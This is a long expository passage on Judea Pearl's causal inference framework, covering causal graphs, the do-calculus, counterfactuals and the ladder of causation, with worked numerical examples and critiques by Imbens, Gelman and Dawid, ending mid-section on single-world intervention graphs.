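# Judea Pearl's causal framework: the do-calculus, structural causal models and the ladder of causation

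## Causal graphs, interventions and the three rungs of the ladder

Judea Pearl's causal framework is a mathematical language for questions about cause and effect. A researcher draws a diagram of what may influence what, then combines it with data to calculate what an action would do, such as how many patients would recover if all of them took a drug. Ordinary statistics describes how quantities vary together. The framework adds one notation for what happens when someone changes one of them, and another for what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

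Pearl, born in Tel Aviv in 1936, trained in electrical engineering and physics and joined the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1970. In the early 1980s he was working on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist such as a doctor making a diagnosis. They handled uncertainty badly, and textbook probability looked impractical because it calls for a table with an entry for every combination of facts. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 1985) proposed a diagram of nodes and arrows that records which facts bear directly on which others, so a program can leave the rest out of its calculation. His work on probability and causality later won him the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

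Pearl at first took the arrows in his networks to express only probability. He and Mackenzie call this a mistake in *The Book of Why* (2018). Experts who drew a network always ran the arrows from cause to effect, and diagnostic systems became unmanageable when their builders reversed them. Probability theory doesn't explain why, since the joint probability of a disease and a symptom can be written equally well as P(disease) P(symptom | disease) or as P(symptom) P(disease | symptom). Pearl eventually settled on stability as the reason, as Peterman recorded in *Turing Award Winner*. If a car maker moves one part to another place in the engine, a fault-finding program written from causes to effects needs only one local change, while a program written from effects to causes needs more extensive changes.

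Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that probability theory cannot express the fact that symptoms do not cause diseases. Even an exact distribution of symptoms and diseases does not settle whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. Pearl concludes that every causal claim rests on some causal assumption that observational data (records of what happened when nobody intervened) cannot test. Researchers outside his school also accept that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis, including Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) in *Causal Inference*, a review of three competing frameworks.

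### What Pearl inherited

Several parts of the framework predate Pearl's work. Pearl (2017), in *The Eight Pillars of Causal Wisdom*, dates "day one" of causal inference to a 1920s paper by the geneticist Sewall Wright. Wright would write the severity of a symptom as y = βx + u, where x is the severity of the disease and u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. Rearranging this gives x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom caused the disease. So Wright added a path diagram, with an arrow from disease to symptom and none in the other direction.

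Pearl's treatment of actions came from economics. In 1943 Trygve Haavelmo asked what consumption would be if a government held national income at a chosen level, and answered by altering only the equation that determined income. Robert Strotz and Herman Wold instead deleted the equation, which they called "wiping out". In papers published in 1960, including *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems* (Wold and Strotz, 1960), they tried to specify when a parameter in a system of equations has a causal meaning. In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, Pearl (2014) traces his method through both steps. In epidemiology, James Robins had developed the G-computation formula, or g-formula, in 1986. It predicts the results of a sequence of treatments, and Pearl's formula for interventions also follows from it. Pearl says a slide shown by the philosopher Peter Spirtes at a 1991 congress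 made the connection to graphs clear to him. The slide showed a causal diagram changing when somebody manipulates a variable.

Wright's rules applied to linear equations. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) takes a more general approach, leaving the form of the equations open and drawing conclusions from the diagram alone.

### Causal graphs and d-separation

A causal graph is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from X to Y means that X may directly affect Y, and a missing arrow means that it does not. Leaving out an arrow is the stronger assumption, because an arrow allows for an effect of any size, including zero, to be estimated from data. Pearl's opening example in 1995 concerns soil fumigants, the worms they kill, and the oat harvest. His graph has no arrow from the worm population before treatment to the harvest, because he assumes that those worms can affect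 the oats only through the conditions that follow treatment, which an agronomist can dispute.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Association alone cannot define a confounder, although researchers have often tried to define it as anything correlated with both the treatment and the outcome. A variable on the causal path from treatment to outcome is also correlated with both, but it is not a confounder.

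Whether two variables are associated depends on the paths between them, and a path can follow arrows in either direction. In a chain, A → B → C, A affects C through B. Suppose smoking affects cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs. Smoking and cancer are then associated, but among people with equal amounts of tar, smoking gives no further information about cancer. A fork, A ← B → C, produces the same pattern because B causes both A and C. Low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so the needle's position is associated with storms, but on days of equal pressure it gives no further information about them.

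A collider, A → B ← C, works the opposite way from a chain or a fork, because learning about the common effect B can make the independent causes A and C dependent. Suppose two fair coins land independently, and a truthful witness reports that at least one shows tails. Three equally likely outcomes remain, and the chance that the second coin shows tails is 2/3. If the first coin turns out to be heads, that chance rises to 1; if it is tails, the chance drops to 1/2.

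Pearl's d-separation test uses a causal graph to identify conditional independences. A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is outside S and has no descendants (variables reachable from it by following arrows forward) in S. If S blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given S in every distribution the graph can produce, whatever the model's equations.

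Data can therefore refute a graph. If S d-separates two variables in the graph but they are associated given S in the data, the graph is wrong. But the chain and the fork imply exactly the same independencies, so, as Pearl and Mackenzie note, no amount of observational data on the three variables will distinguish them. Changing A changes C in the chain but not in the fork, so predicting the effect of a change requires knowing from some other source which graph is right.

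### Structural causal models and the do-operator

In Pearl's framework, a causal graph represents a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable and a probability distribution over unobserved background factors. Each equation determines a variable's value from its direct causes and background factors. For illness severity Z, treatment X and recovery Y, the model might be Z = f_Z(U_Z), X = f_X(Z, U_X) and Y = f_Y(X, Z, U_Y), where the U's are the background factors. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so the right side determines the left but not the reverse. All the randomness comes from the U's, and their values determine every other variable. Pearl also assumes that each equation is autonomous, meaning that it can be changed without changing the others.

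The expression do(x) means setting X to the value x by outside action, rather than observing that X has that value. In the model, this action replaces X's equation with X = x. The expression P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in the altered model.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) use two dice to illustrate the difference between seeing a variable's value and setting it. Let X be the sum of the dice and Y their difference. Anyone who sees that X = 2 knows that both dice show 1, so Y must be 0. If the person running the game instead sets X to 2 by announcing that sum whatever the dice show, the probability that Y = 0 stays at 1/6, because the announcement is not evidence about the dice.

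Usually nobody knows the equations. A causal Bayesian network gets by with less: a causal graph with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Provided that the background factors of different variables are independent of one another, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable,

P(v_1, …, v_n) = P(v_1 | pa_1) × … × P(v_n | pa_n),

where pa_i stands for the values of the direct causes ("parents") of the i-th variable. For the treatment model, with arrows from Z to X, from Z to Y and from X to Y, this becomes

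P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z).

The factor P(x | z) describes how patients come to receive treatment. Under do(x) that process no longer operates, so its factor disappears and the others stay as they were:

P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z) P(y | x, z).

### Seeing and doing in one example

Let half of all patients be severely ill (Z = 1). Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Mild cases recover with probability 0.9 if treated and 0.8 if not, and severe cases with probability 0.5 and 0.4. Among 1,000 such patients one would expect these numbers:

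| Patients | Treated | Of whom recover | Untreated | Of whom recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The treatment helps both severely and mildly ill patients, but treated patients recover less often overall than untreated ones (0.58 against 0.72). This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it occurs here because four in five of the treated patients were severely ill to begin with.

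To find what the treatment does, sum the last formula over the values of Z:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

This is the back-door adjustment formula. Treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, and treating no one gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60, so the treatment raises recovery by ten percentage points. The observed rate for the treated uses the same sum with P(z | x) in place of P(z): 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58. Seeing and doing give different rates here only because P(z | x) describes the patients whom doctors chose to treat, while P(z) describes the whole population.

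The error can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug whose takers survive with probability 0.74, compared with 0.32 for everyone else. Yet survival would be 0.25 if everyone took the drug and 0.40 if no one did. The takers do better because doctors in the model prescribe the drug for a symptom that appears only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease.

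Pearl's back-door criterion sets two conditions for adjusting for a set of variables S. No member of S may be a descendant of X, and S must block every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. These "back-door" paths carry association that X did not cause. In the example, the only back-door path is X ← Z → Y, and adjusting for Z blocks it.

The criterion rules out the common practice of adjusting for every recorded variable. Suppose A influences both treatment X and a variable M, measured before treatment, while B influences both M and recovery Y. The path is X ← A → M ← B → Y. Because M is a collider, this path is already blocked, and adjusting for M opens it and introduces bias.

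Under the criterion, the same table can support opposite medical decisions, depending on the graph. Choosing between them requires knowing the order of events and what caused them. If the numbers stayed the same but Z were a complication that the treatment often causes, the arrow would run from X to Z, leaving no back-door path. Adjusting for Z would then hide part of the treatment's effect. The correct comparison would be the raw one, 0.58 against 0.72, which shows that the treatment does harm. Pearl and Mackenzie make the same point with a drug that works by lowering blood pressure.

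Adjustment also requires data on the right variables. If nobody recorded how ill the patients were, researchers cannot apply the formula, though in some such cases they can still get an answer using the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus.

### The ladder of causation

Pearl's ladder of causation sorts questions by what it takes to answer them. The lowest rung is association, or seeing. An example is the probability that a patient who happened to be treated recovers, written P(y | x). This probability is 0.58, and observational data are enough to estimate it.

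The second rung is intervention, or doing. The proportion of people who would recover if we treated everyone is P(y | do(x)), here 0.70, and finding it requires either an experiment or a causal graph together with data. *The Book of Why* and *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* both give the example of a shop that is considering doubling a price. The shop cannot predict the result from sales records alone, because customers may behave differently under the new price than they did in the past.

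On the third rung are counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened under a different action, given what did happen. A patient went untreated and did not recover. Would treatment have saved this patient? To write that down Pearl uses the potential outcome Y_x, the value that Y would take for a given individual if X were set to x. The notation is older than his framework and goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin, who took Y_x as a starting point. In a structural causal model it has a definition: keep the individual's background factors, replace X's equation with X = x, and solve for Y. The question about the patient becomes

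P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0),

which combines a world where the patient had the treatment with the actual one, where the patient did not. Averaged over the population, Y_x leads back to the second rung, since P(Y_x = y) equals P(y | do(x)). The averages 0.70 and 0.60 do not settle the individual case, however, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

A model sufficient to answer questions on one rung is also sufficient for those below it, but generally not for those above it. The causal hierarchy theorem later made this limit precise. Three disputes follow: whether researchers can draw causal graphs good enough to use in practice, whether counterfactuals that no experiment can check are legitimate, and whether a system trained on data alone can reason about causes.

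## The do-calculus: computing the effect of an action from observational data

Back-door adjustment works only if researchers have measured enough variables to block every back-door path. In 1995, Pearl made the broader claim that, given a causal graph, researchers can use algebra to find out whether an effect can be computed without an experiment and, if so, to derive the formula. He calls an effect identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the observed variables uniquely determine it.

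In Pearl's oat-field example, farmers decide which plots to fumigate partly based on last year's worms. Nobody counted those worms or the birds that eat worms, but his graph implies that the treatment, the harvest and three worm counts from the current season are enough to calculate the effect of fumigation. The graph also shows that the effect could still be calculated if an unmeasured factor influenced both the harvest and the worm count taken just after treatment, but not if it influenced both the harvest and the end-of-season count.

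### The three rules

The do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). The aim is to eliminate every "do", so that observational data are enough to estimate the resulting expression. Each rule requires d-separation in an altered copy of the graph. Removing the arrows into a variable represents an action that sets it. Removing the arrows out of a variable leaves only its back-door paths, so any remaining association does not come from that variable's effects. In the rules, X, Y, Z and W are disjoint sets of variables, and X and W may be empty.

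Rule 1 allows a researcher to insert or delete an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X. This is ordinary d-separation, applied to the situation after the action. If Z gives no further information about Y in that situation, the researcher can leave it out.

Rule 2 allows a researcher to exchange an action for an observation:

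P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. No open back-door path then connects Z with Y, so setting Z and seeing Z lead to the same prediction. A randomised trial meets this condition without any adjustment, because only chance determines who gets the treatment.

Rule 3 allows a researcher to insert or delete an action:

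P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows into those members of Z that are not ancestors of W. (An ancestor of W is a variable from which arrows lead forward to W, once the arrows into X are gone.) In plain terms, a researcher can ignore an action that has no way of affecting Y.

The clause about ancestors stops rule 3 from wrongly dropping an action when we condition on one of its effects. Suppose a disease Y causes a fever Z, which raises a thermometer reading W. Heating people artificially does not give them the disease, and a high reading is evidence of the disease only when the fever arose naturally, so P(y | do(z), w) differs from P(y | w). Because the fever is an ancestor of the reading, the clause keeps the arrow from disease to fever in the graph, and rule 3 does not apply.

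### Smoking, tar and cancer

Pearl's best-known application concerns smoking (X), tar in the lungs (Z) and lung cancer (Y). Suppose that smoking affects cancer only through tar, and that an unmeasured gene U may both create a craving for nicotine and cause cancer. The graph is X → Z → Y, together with X ← U → Y. Researchers cannot adjust for a gene they have not measured, but they can measure tar. Ordinary probability theory gives the starting point:

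P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | do(x)) P(y | do(x), z).

The rules then remove do(x) from both factors.

1. P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x), by rule 2. Without the arrow out of X, the only path between X and Z is X ← U → Y ← Z, and the collider Y blocks it.
2. P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), do(z)), by rule 2. Without the arrows into X and out of Z, no path connects Z with Y.
3. P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(z)), by rule 3. Without the arrows into X and Z, no path connects X with Y. Once someone has set the amount of tar, smoking makes no further difference.

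What remains is P(y | do(z)), the effect of tar on cancer. To calculate it, divide the population by smoking habit, written x′ to keep it apart from the value x that the action sets:

P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | do(z), x′) P(x′ | do(z)).

4. P(x′ | do(z)) = P(x′), by rule 3. Without the arrow into Z, the collider Y blocks the only path between Z and X. Changing people's tar does not change who smokes.
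5. P(y | do(z), x′) = P(y | z, x′), by rule 2. Without the arrow out of Z, the only path to Y is Z ← X ← U → Y, and X blocks it.

Putting the pieces together gives the front-door formula, which has no "do" on the right and no U:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

Suppose half of all people smoke, and tar builds up in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. The following percentages develop cancer:

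| | Without tar | With tar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 10% | 20% |
| Smokers | 30% | 40% |

Among smokers the cancer rate is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.39. Among non-smokers it is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.11. To find how much of this gap smoking causes, first calculate the effect of tar. If everyone had tar, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.30, and if no one had it, 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20. Then weight these two rates by how often tar builds up with and without smoking:

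P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.29

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.21

So smoking raises the risk of cancer by 8 percentage points, although the observed gap is 28.

We can check the front-door formula with an invented gene. Suppose half of all people carry it, and 75% of carriers and 25% of non-carriers smoke. Carrying the gene adds 40 percentage points to the risk of cancer, tar adds 10, and there is no other risk. These assumptions reproduce every number in the table. If everyone smoked, the cancer rate would be 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.29, the same value the formula gives without any data on the gene.

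The answer depends heavily on the assumption that no arrow runs directly from smoking to cancer. Suppose instead that there is no such gene, and smoking causes cancer directly as well as through tar. The table could be the same, but the whole 28-point gap would be the effect of smoking. Either graph can produce any distribution of the three variables, so no amount of observational data on smoking, tar and cancer will show which is right.

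### Effects that no method can compute

If nobody measured tar, the graph shrinks to X → Y with an unobserved common cause of both. Two models can then produce the same observational data but imply different effects. In the first, the common cause doesn't affect cancer, and smoking raises the risk from 0.11 to 0.39. In the second, smoking is harmless, and the common cause is a gene carried by half of all people. 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers smoke, and cancer develops in 42.5% of carriers and 7.5% of non-carriers. The cancer rate is then 0.9 × 0.425 + 0.1 × 0.075 = 0.39 among smokers and 0.11 among non-smokers, as in the first model. But if everyone stopped smoking, the overall rate would fall from 0.25 to 0.11 in the first model and stay at 0.25 in the second.

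Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, use pairs of models to prove that an effect is not identifiable. If two models fit both the graph and the data but imply different effects, no calculation from the graph and the data can be right for both.

In 1995 Pearl did not know whether his three rules could derive every identifiable effect, so when a researcher failed to find a derivation, the rules might have been too weak. In 2006 Huang and Valtorta, and independently Shpitser and Pearl, proved that the rules are complete, which means that if they cannot derive an effect, no method can without further assumptions. Shpitser and Pearl also gave an algorithm that finds a formula for every identifiable effect, so researchers no longer have to search for a derivation by trial and error.

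The effect of X on Y is unidentifiable whenever X shares a hidden common cause with a variable it directly affects on the way to Y. The smoking graph does not have this problem because the gene affects smoking and cancer but not tar. If the gene also affected tar directly, the effect of smoking on cancer could not be computed from observational data.

Completeness concerns only what follows from the graph, and other kinds of assumption can make it possible to calculate more effects. For example, when some patients in a randomized trial do not take their assigned treatment, Pearl notes that the graph and the data give only upper and lower bounds on the treatment's effect. If the effect is linear, however, it can be calculated exactly by dividing the assignment's effect on the outcome by its effect on the treatment taken.

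### The dispute over graphs in practice

Pearl grants that observational studies usually cannot test the assumptions in a graph. His critics reply that justifying those assumptions is the hardest part of the work, and that his framework leaves it undone. The economist Guido Imbens makes the most detailed case in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019). He praises graphs as a clear way to present assumptions, but argues that checking whether an effect is identifiable is much easier than finding a graph that other researchers will believe.

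The missing arrows in a causal diagram are hard to defend, because each one assumes that one variable has no direct effect on another, and it is easy to think of a reason why it might. In the oat field example, Imbens points out that the birds may eat seeds as well as worms, and that fumigation may affect the birds' other food. The statistician David Freedman objected to the smoking example, arguing that the gene might also affect tar, that smoking might cause cancer in other ways, and that nobody can accurately measure tar in living people. Imbens adds that a hazardous workplace might cause both tar deposits and cancer.

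In *The Book of Why*, Pearl accepts Freedman's criticism of this example and says he would defer to cancer specialists. Imbens objects that if nobody will defend the assumptions behind the standard example, convincing examples are probably rare. He contrasts Pearl's "toy" models with other methods that economists adopted quickly after seeing them work on real problems.

Economists also rely on knowledge that is hard to express in a causal diagram. They often know the direction of an effect, for example that a higher price does not make people buy more. Suppose that offering a drug to randomly chosen patients raises the share who take it from 20% to 80%, and the share who recover from 50% to 56%. If the offer affects recovery only through the drug, and nobody refuses the drug because of the offer, then the offer changed what 60% of patients did. Among those patients, the drug raised recovery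 by 0.06 / 0.60, or ten percentage points. An arrow from offer to drug does not express the second assumption, which is called monotonicity. Imbens and Joshua Angrist derived this result in 1994 using potential outcomes, and Pearl and Mackenzie concede that such methods can go beyond the do-calculus.

Pearl's warning against adjusting for colliders has the same problem of missing arrows. In one of his examples, the collider is seat-belt use. It depends on people's attitudes to social norms, which also affect smoking, and on their attitudes to health, which also affect cancer. Imbens replies that people who care about their health probably smoke less as well. If the graph includes an arrow from attitudes to health to smoking, the estimate is biased whether or not the researcher adjusts for seat-belt use, and the graph does not show which bias is smaller.

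Researchers also disagree about what do(x) means when several actions could produce x. Losing weight through exercise may affect a person's risk of death differently from losing it through surgery. Pearl says that do(obesity = x) describes an idealised intervention that changes obesity and leaves everything else alone. Imbens doubts that policymakers would care about an intervention that nobody can carry out. Pearl's definition is coherent, but Imbens is right about practice, because a government has to choose between actual programmes.

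The statistician Andrew Gelman shares some of these doubts. In *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, Gelman (2019) agrees that statisticians often pay too little attention to where their assumptions come from. But he doesn't think the do-operator makes sense as a general construct, and he rejects the suggestion that scientists needed Pearl's calculus to answer causal questions. He says that in the problems he has studied, "everything is connected to everything else", which would leave few arrows to omit from a causal diagram. Pearl responded by asking whether anyone could make progress on causal problems without dealing with identification. Gelman answered that he had always considered identification necessary, so they disagree less on that point than their exchange suggests.

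Pearl's main defence is that some assumptions are unavoidable, and a graph lets people examine them. Users of potential outcomes often assume "ignorability", meaning that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes among people with the same measured characteristics. Pearl thinks that nobody can judge such a statement directly, whereas an expert can judge whether a gene affects tar. The objections to the smoking graph support him, because each proposed cause corresponds to a particular missing arrow. But a graph can require more assumptions than a researcher needs. Wang and colleagues point out that ignorability usually concerns a single effect, while a causal graph without hidden common causes covers many pairs of variables at once.

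### Front-door estimates from real data

Few researchers have applied the front-door formula to real data. Glynn and Kashin (2018), in *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding*, argue that it can be useful even when its assumptions fail. Their main evidence comes from a US job-training programme for which a randomised experiment provides a benchmark. Signing up is the treatment, turning up for training is the intermediate step, and later earnings are the outcome. About 43% of the men who signed up never turned up for training. The front-door method compares their earnings with those of the men who did, then multiplies the difference by the share who turned up (57%). It needs no data on people who never signed up.

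In *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, Glynn and Kashin report a front-door estimate of $1,375 for adult men. This is slightly above the experimental benchmark, but within the experiment's 95% confidence interval. They had expected an overestimate, because people who turn up for training are probably more diligent than those who don't. When they used earnings from before the programme to correct for this, the estimate fell to $1,345, closer to the benchmark. Among married men, the front-door estimates had smaller errors than standard adjustment with every set of background variables they tried.

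The same researchers studied early voting in Florida, where the front-door method gave effects on turnout that they call "implausibly large". People who used early voting in 2008 were more likely to vote anyway than those who didn't. The method's assumptions fail in both studies, but the error was small in the job-training study and large in the Florida study. Success in the job-training study is therefore weak evidence of how well the method will work elsewhere, unless researchers can judge the likely size of the error beforehand.

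In *The Paper of How*, Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024) argue that the assumptions do hold in one case. They analysed 95.6 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in 2019 to find out whether agreeing to share a ride makes passengers tip less. Thrifty passengers may be more likely to share and less likely to tip, which confounds the comparison. But a passenger who agrees to share ends up sharing only if the app finds a match, which happened 70% of the time. The researchers compared rides between the same two areas in the same two-hour period, and controlled for the fare. They argue that under those conditions, whether the app finds a match is as good as random.

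With those same controls, passengers who agreed to share were 6.3 percentage points less likely to tip. The front-door estimate of the effect is a drop of only about 0.8 points. Agreeing to share raised the probability of actually sharing by 0.677, sharing lowered the probability of a tip by 0.0115, and the product of the two is 0.0078. By this estimate, the other 5.5 points come from differences between passengers who agree to share and those who don't.

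That conclusion assumes there is no direct arrow from agreeing to share to tipping. If choosing the cheaper service itself made people feel less obliged to tip, even when they ended up riding alone, the method would wrongly count that effect as a difference between passengers. Bellemare and colleagues give reasons for leaving out the arrow, but they have no experiment to check that the estimate is correct. The study still answers Imbens's request for realistic examples better than the smoking graph does, because the matching process gives a concrete reason to believe one of the main assumptions.

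Comparisons with experiments could settle the dispute, but more theorems would not, since the critics accept the mathematics. Researchers would publish a graph and an estimate, then run a randomised experiment on the same population, and repeat this across many topics. The results would show how often graph-based estimates come close, whether they beat the methods economists already use, and whether experts can tell in advance which graphs to trust. Ride-hailing companies could run one such test by choosing at random which passengers see shared rides as the default.

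## Structural causal models: counterfactuals and the dispute over testing them

An experiment or a causal Bayesian network can give the share of similar patients who would recover with treatment and the share who would recover without it, but not the share who would recover either way. So neither determines what would have happened to an individual patient under a different treatment. The equations of a structural causal model do, because they assign each individual an outcome under every treatment.

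### Computing a counterfactual in three steps

Pearl computes a counterfactual from the equations as follows:

1. Use what happened to infer the individual's background factors, or the probabilities of their possible values.
2. Replace the equation for the action with the value in question, and leave the other equations alone.
3. Solve the altered equations, using the background factors from step 1.

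Pearl illustrates this with a linear equation, y = βx + u. Suppose each hour of tutoring adds two points to an exam score, so y = 2x + u, and a student who had three hours scored 70. Then u, which stands for everything else about the student, must be 64. With five hours of tutoring, the same student would have scored 2 × 5 + 64 = 74. Here a single observation determines u exactly, but in other models several values of u may fit what happened, and the answer is then a probability.

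### Two models that no trial can tell apart

Let X = 1 mean that a patient receives treatment and Y = 1 that the patient survives. X and the background factor U are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In model A, Y = U. In model B, Y = X xor U, which equals 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1.

| Patients | Model A, untreated | Model A, treated | Model B, untreated | Model B, treated |
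|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 (half) | dies | dies | dies | survives |
| U = 1 (half) | survives | survives | survives | dies |

The treatment affects nobody in model A, whereas in model B it helps half of all patients and harms the other half. Yet P(Y = 1 | do(x)) is 0.5 in both models, with or without treatment. Both models also give the same observational distribution, in which each combination of treatment and outcome has probability 1/4. Both fit the graph X → Y, because an arrow allows for an effect of zero.

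Suppose a patient received the treatment and died. In model A, Y = 0 implies that U = 0. Setting X to 0 leaves Y at 0, so the chance that the patient would have survived without treatment is 0. In model B, 1 xor U = 0 implies that U = 1. Setting X to 0 gives 0 xor 1 = 1, so that chance is 1. The treatment killed this patient in model B and made no difference in model A, but both models predict 50% survival in both groups of a randomised trial, whatever its size.

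These models are the two extremes. If the treatment helps a share q of patients, harms an equal share and leaves the rest unaffected, half the patients in each group of the trial still die. The chance that the dead patient would have survived is then 2q, which can range from 0 to 1.

A trial that recorded U would distinguish the models, because in model B treatment would save everyone with U = 0 and kill everyone with U = 1. Wang and colleagues repeat an example in which this kind of information is available. Someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and you say heads and lose. On average, your choice makes no difference to your winnings, but on this occasion tails would have won you $10,000. We accept that counterfactual because we can see how the coin landed and don't believe that the guess affected it. In the patient's case, nobody has observed a variable that plays the coin's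 role, and there may not be one.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pairs like A and B are typical, according to the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. Two models are equivalent on a rung of the ladder if they give the same answer to every question on that rung. For a given model, a higher rung "collapses" to a lower one if every model equivalent to it on the lower rung is also equivalent to it on the higher, so that complete data from the lower rung would settle every question on the higher one. The theorem states that the models for which any rung collapses form a set of measure zero.

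If someone picked a model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the chance of picking one that collapses would be zero, just as a dart thrown at a line has no chance of hitting one exact point chosen in advance. Such models do exist. For example, if every treated patient survives and every untreated patient dies, a trial reveals what would have happened to everyone.

A small change to model A shows why collapse is so rare. In the changed model, treatment kills a tiny share of the patients who would have survived either way and saves an equal share of those who would have died either way. The two changes cancel out in every trial, but they alter the answer about the dead patient. The proof uses swaps of this kind to show that the third rung almost never collapses to the second. The second rung never collapses to the first, because for every model there is another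 that matches all its observational data but gives a different result for some intervention.

The theorem assumes that the data came from a structural causal model without cycles, with finitely many variables that each take finitely many values. It does not assume that the graph is known or that the background factors are independent. A faster computer or a larger sample would not help, because the rival models imply exactly the same distribution of data. The theorem does not rule out causal inference, since the do-calculus can answer second-rung questions from observational data when a researcher supplies the graph. "Almost all" refers to a mathematical space of models, and real mechanisms are not random draws from that space, so they can be exceptions. One example is a lamp that lights exactly when its switch is on.

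In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved a version of the causal hierarchy theorem that uses topology instead of measure. They concluded that no experiment can verify an assumption strong enough to derive arbitrary counterfactuals from observational and experimental data.

### Potential outcomes without graphs

Donald Rubin's approach starts with a table that has a row for each patient and a column for each treatment. The entries are the potential outcomes, and for each patient the researcher sees only one of them. Causal inference is then a problem of missing data. Rubin and his followers need no graph and no equations for how the outcomes arise. In a randomised trial, random assignment determines which entry in each row the researcher sees, so comparing the two groups gives the average effect whatever the mechanism is.

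The approach itself assumes that each treatment has only one version and that one patient's outcome does not depend on who else receives the treatment. The second assumption fails for many vaccines, which also protect the neighbours of the people who get them.

Pearl objects that Rubin leaves the potential outcome undefined. He also shows that counterfactuals defined by structural equations obey the rules that Rubin's followers assume. One of these rules is that a person who chose a treatment and recovered would also have recovered if someone else had assigned it. So Rubin's algebra remains valid in Pearl's framework, and they disagree mainly about where assumptions should come from.

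### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid rejects Rubin's table altogether. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he points out that nobody can observe what would have happened under a different treatment, or check assumptions about it, even though a study's conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Models A and B illustrate the problem because they differ only in how they pair the entries in the table's two columns, and nobody can observe both entries for the same patient.

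Dawid's alternative is decision theory. A person deciding whether to take aspirin needs two probability distributions for the headache, one for each choice, and picks the one with the better expected result. The calculation doesn't depend on how the two outcomes are related in the same person. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he complains that even philosophers rarely distinguish hypotheticals from counterfactuals. "If I take an aspirin, will my headache go?" is a hypothetical, and he regards answering it as a kind of forecasting. "My headache went after I took an aspirin; would it have gone anyway?" is a counterfactual.

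He also has a philosophical reason. Rubin's table assumes that each patient already has a definite outcome for each treatment. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) argues that this makes sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics fully determine the future. Even then, it is hard to allow for things that happen to the patient after treatment.

Pearl replies that a joint claim about two incompatible actions has a clear meaning. "This patient would survive with the drug and die without it" means that the patient's background factors produce survival in the equations with X = 1 and death in those with X = 0. Any probability distribution over the background factors therefore gives the claim a probability. This answers the charge that such claims are meaningless, but leaves open whether anyone can test them, because the probability depends on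 which equations are right. Researchers have recently tried to keep counterfactuals without Pearl's determinism. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, defines their probabilities directly for models with probabilistic mechanisms.

Dawid's objection applies to only some of the claims made in Rubin's notation. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) agrees with him that data cannot refute any claim about the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes, but notes that data can refute claims about each outcome separately. For example, a trial can show that 70% of patients would recover with treatment and 60% without it. These rates are enough for choosing a policy, and Dawid says that the two approaches give essentially the same answers to such questions.

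### Graphs for a single world

Thomas Richardson and James Robins take a middle position, keeping potential outcomes and graphs but avoiding assumptions that link different hypothetical worlds. Their single-world intervention graph splits the treatment variable into two nodes. One node stands for the treatment the patient would naturally receive and keeps the incoming arrows. The other stands for the value x that someone imposes and keeps the outgoing arrows. Every variable downstream of the imposed value becomes a potential outcome, such as Y_x.

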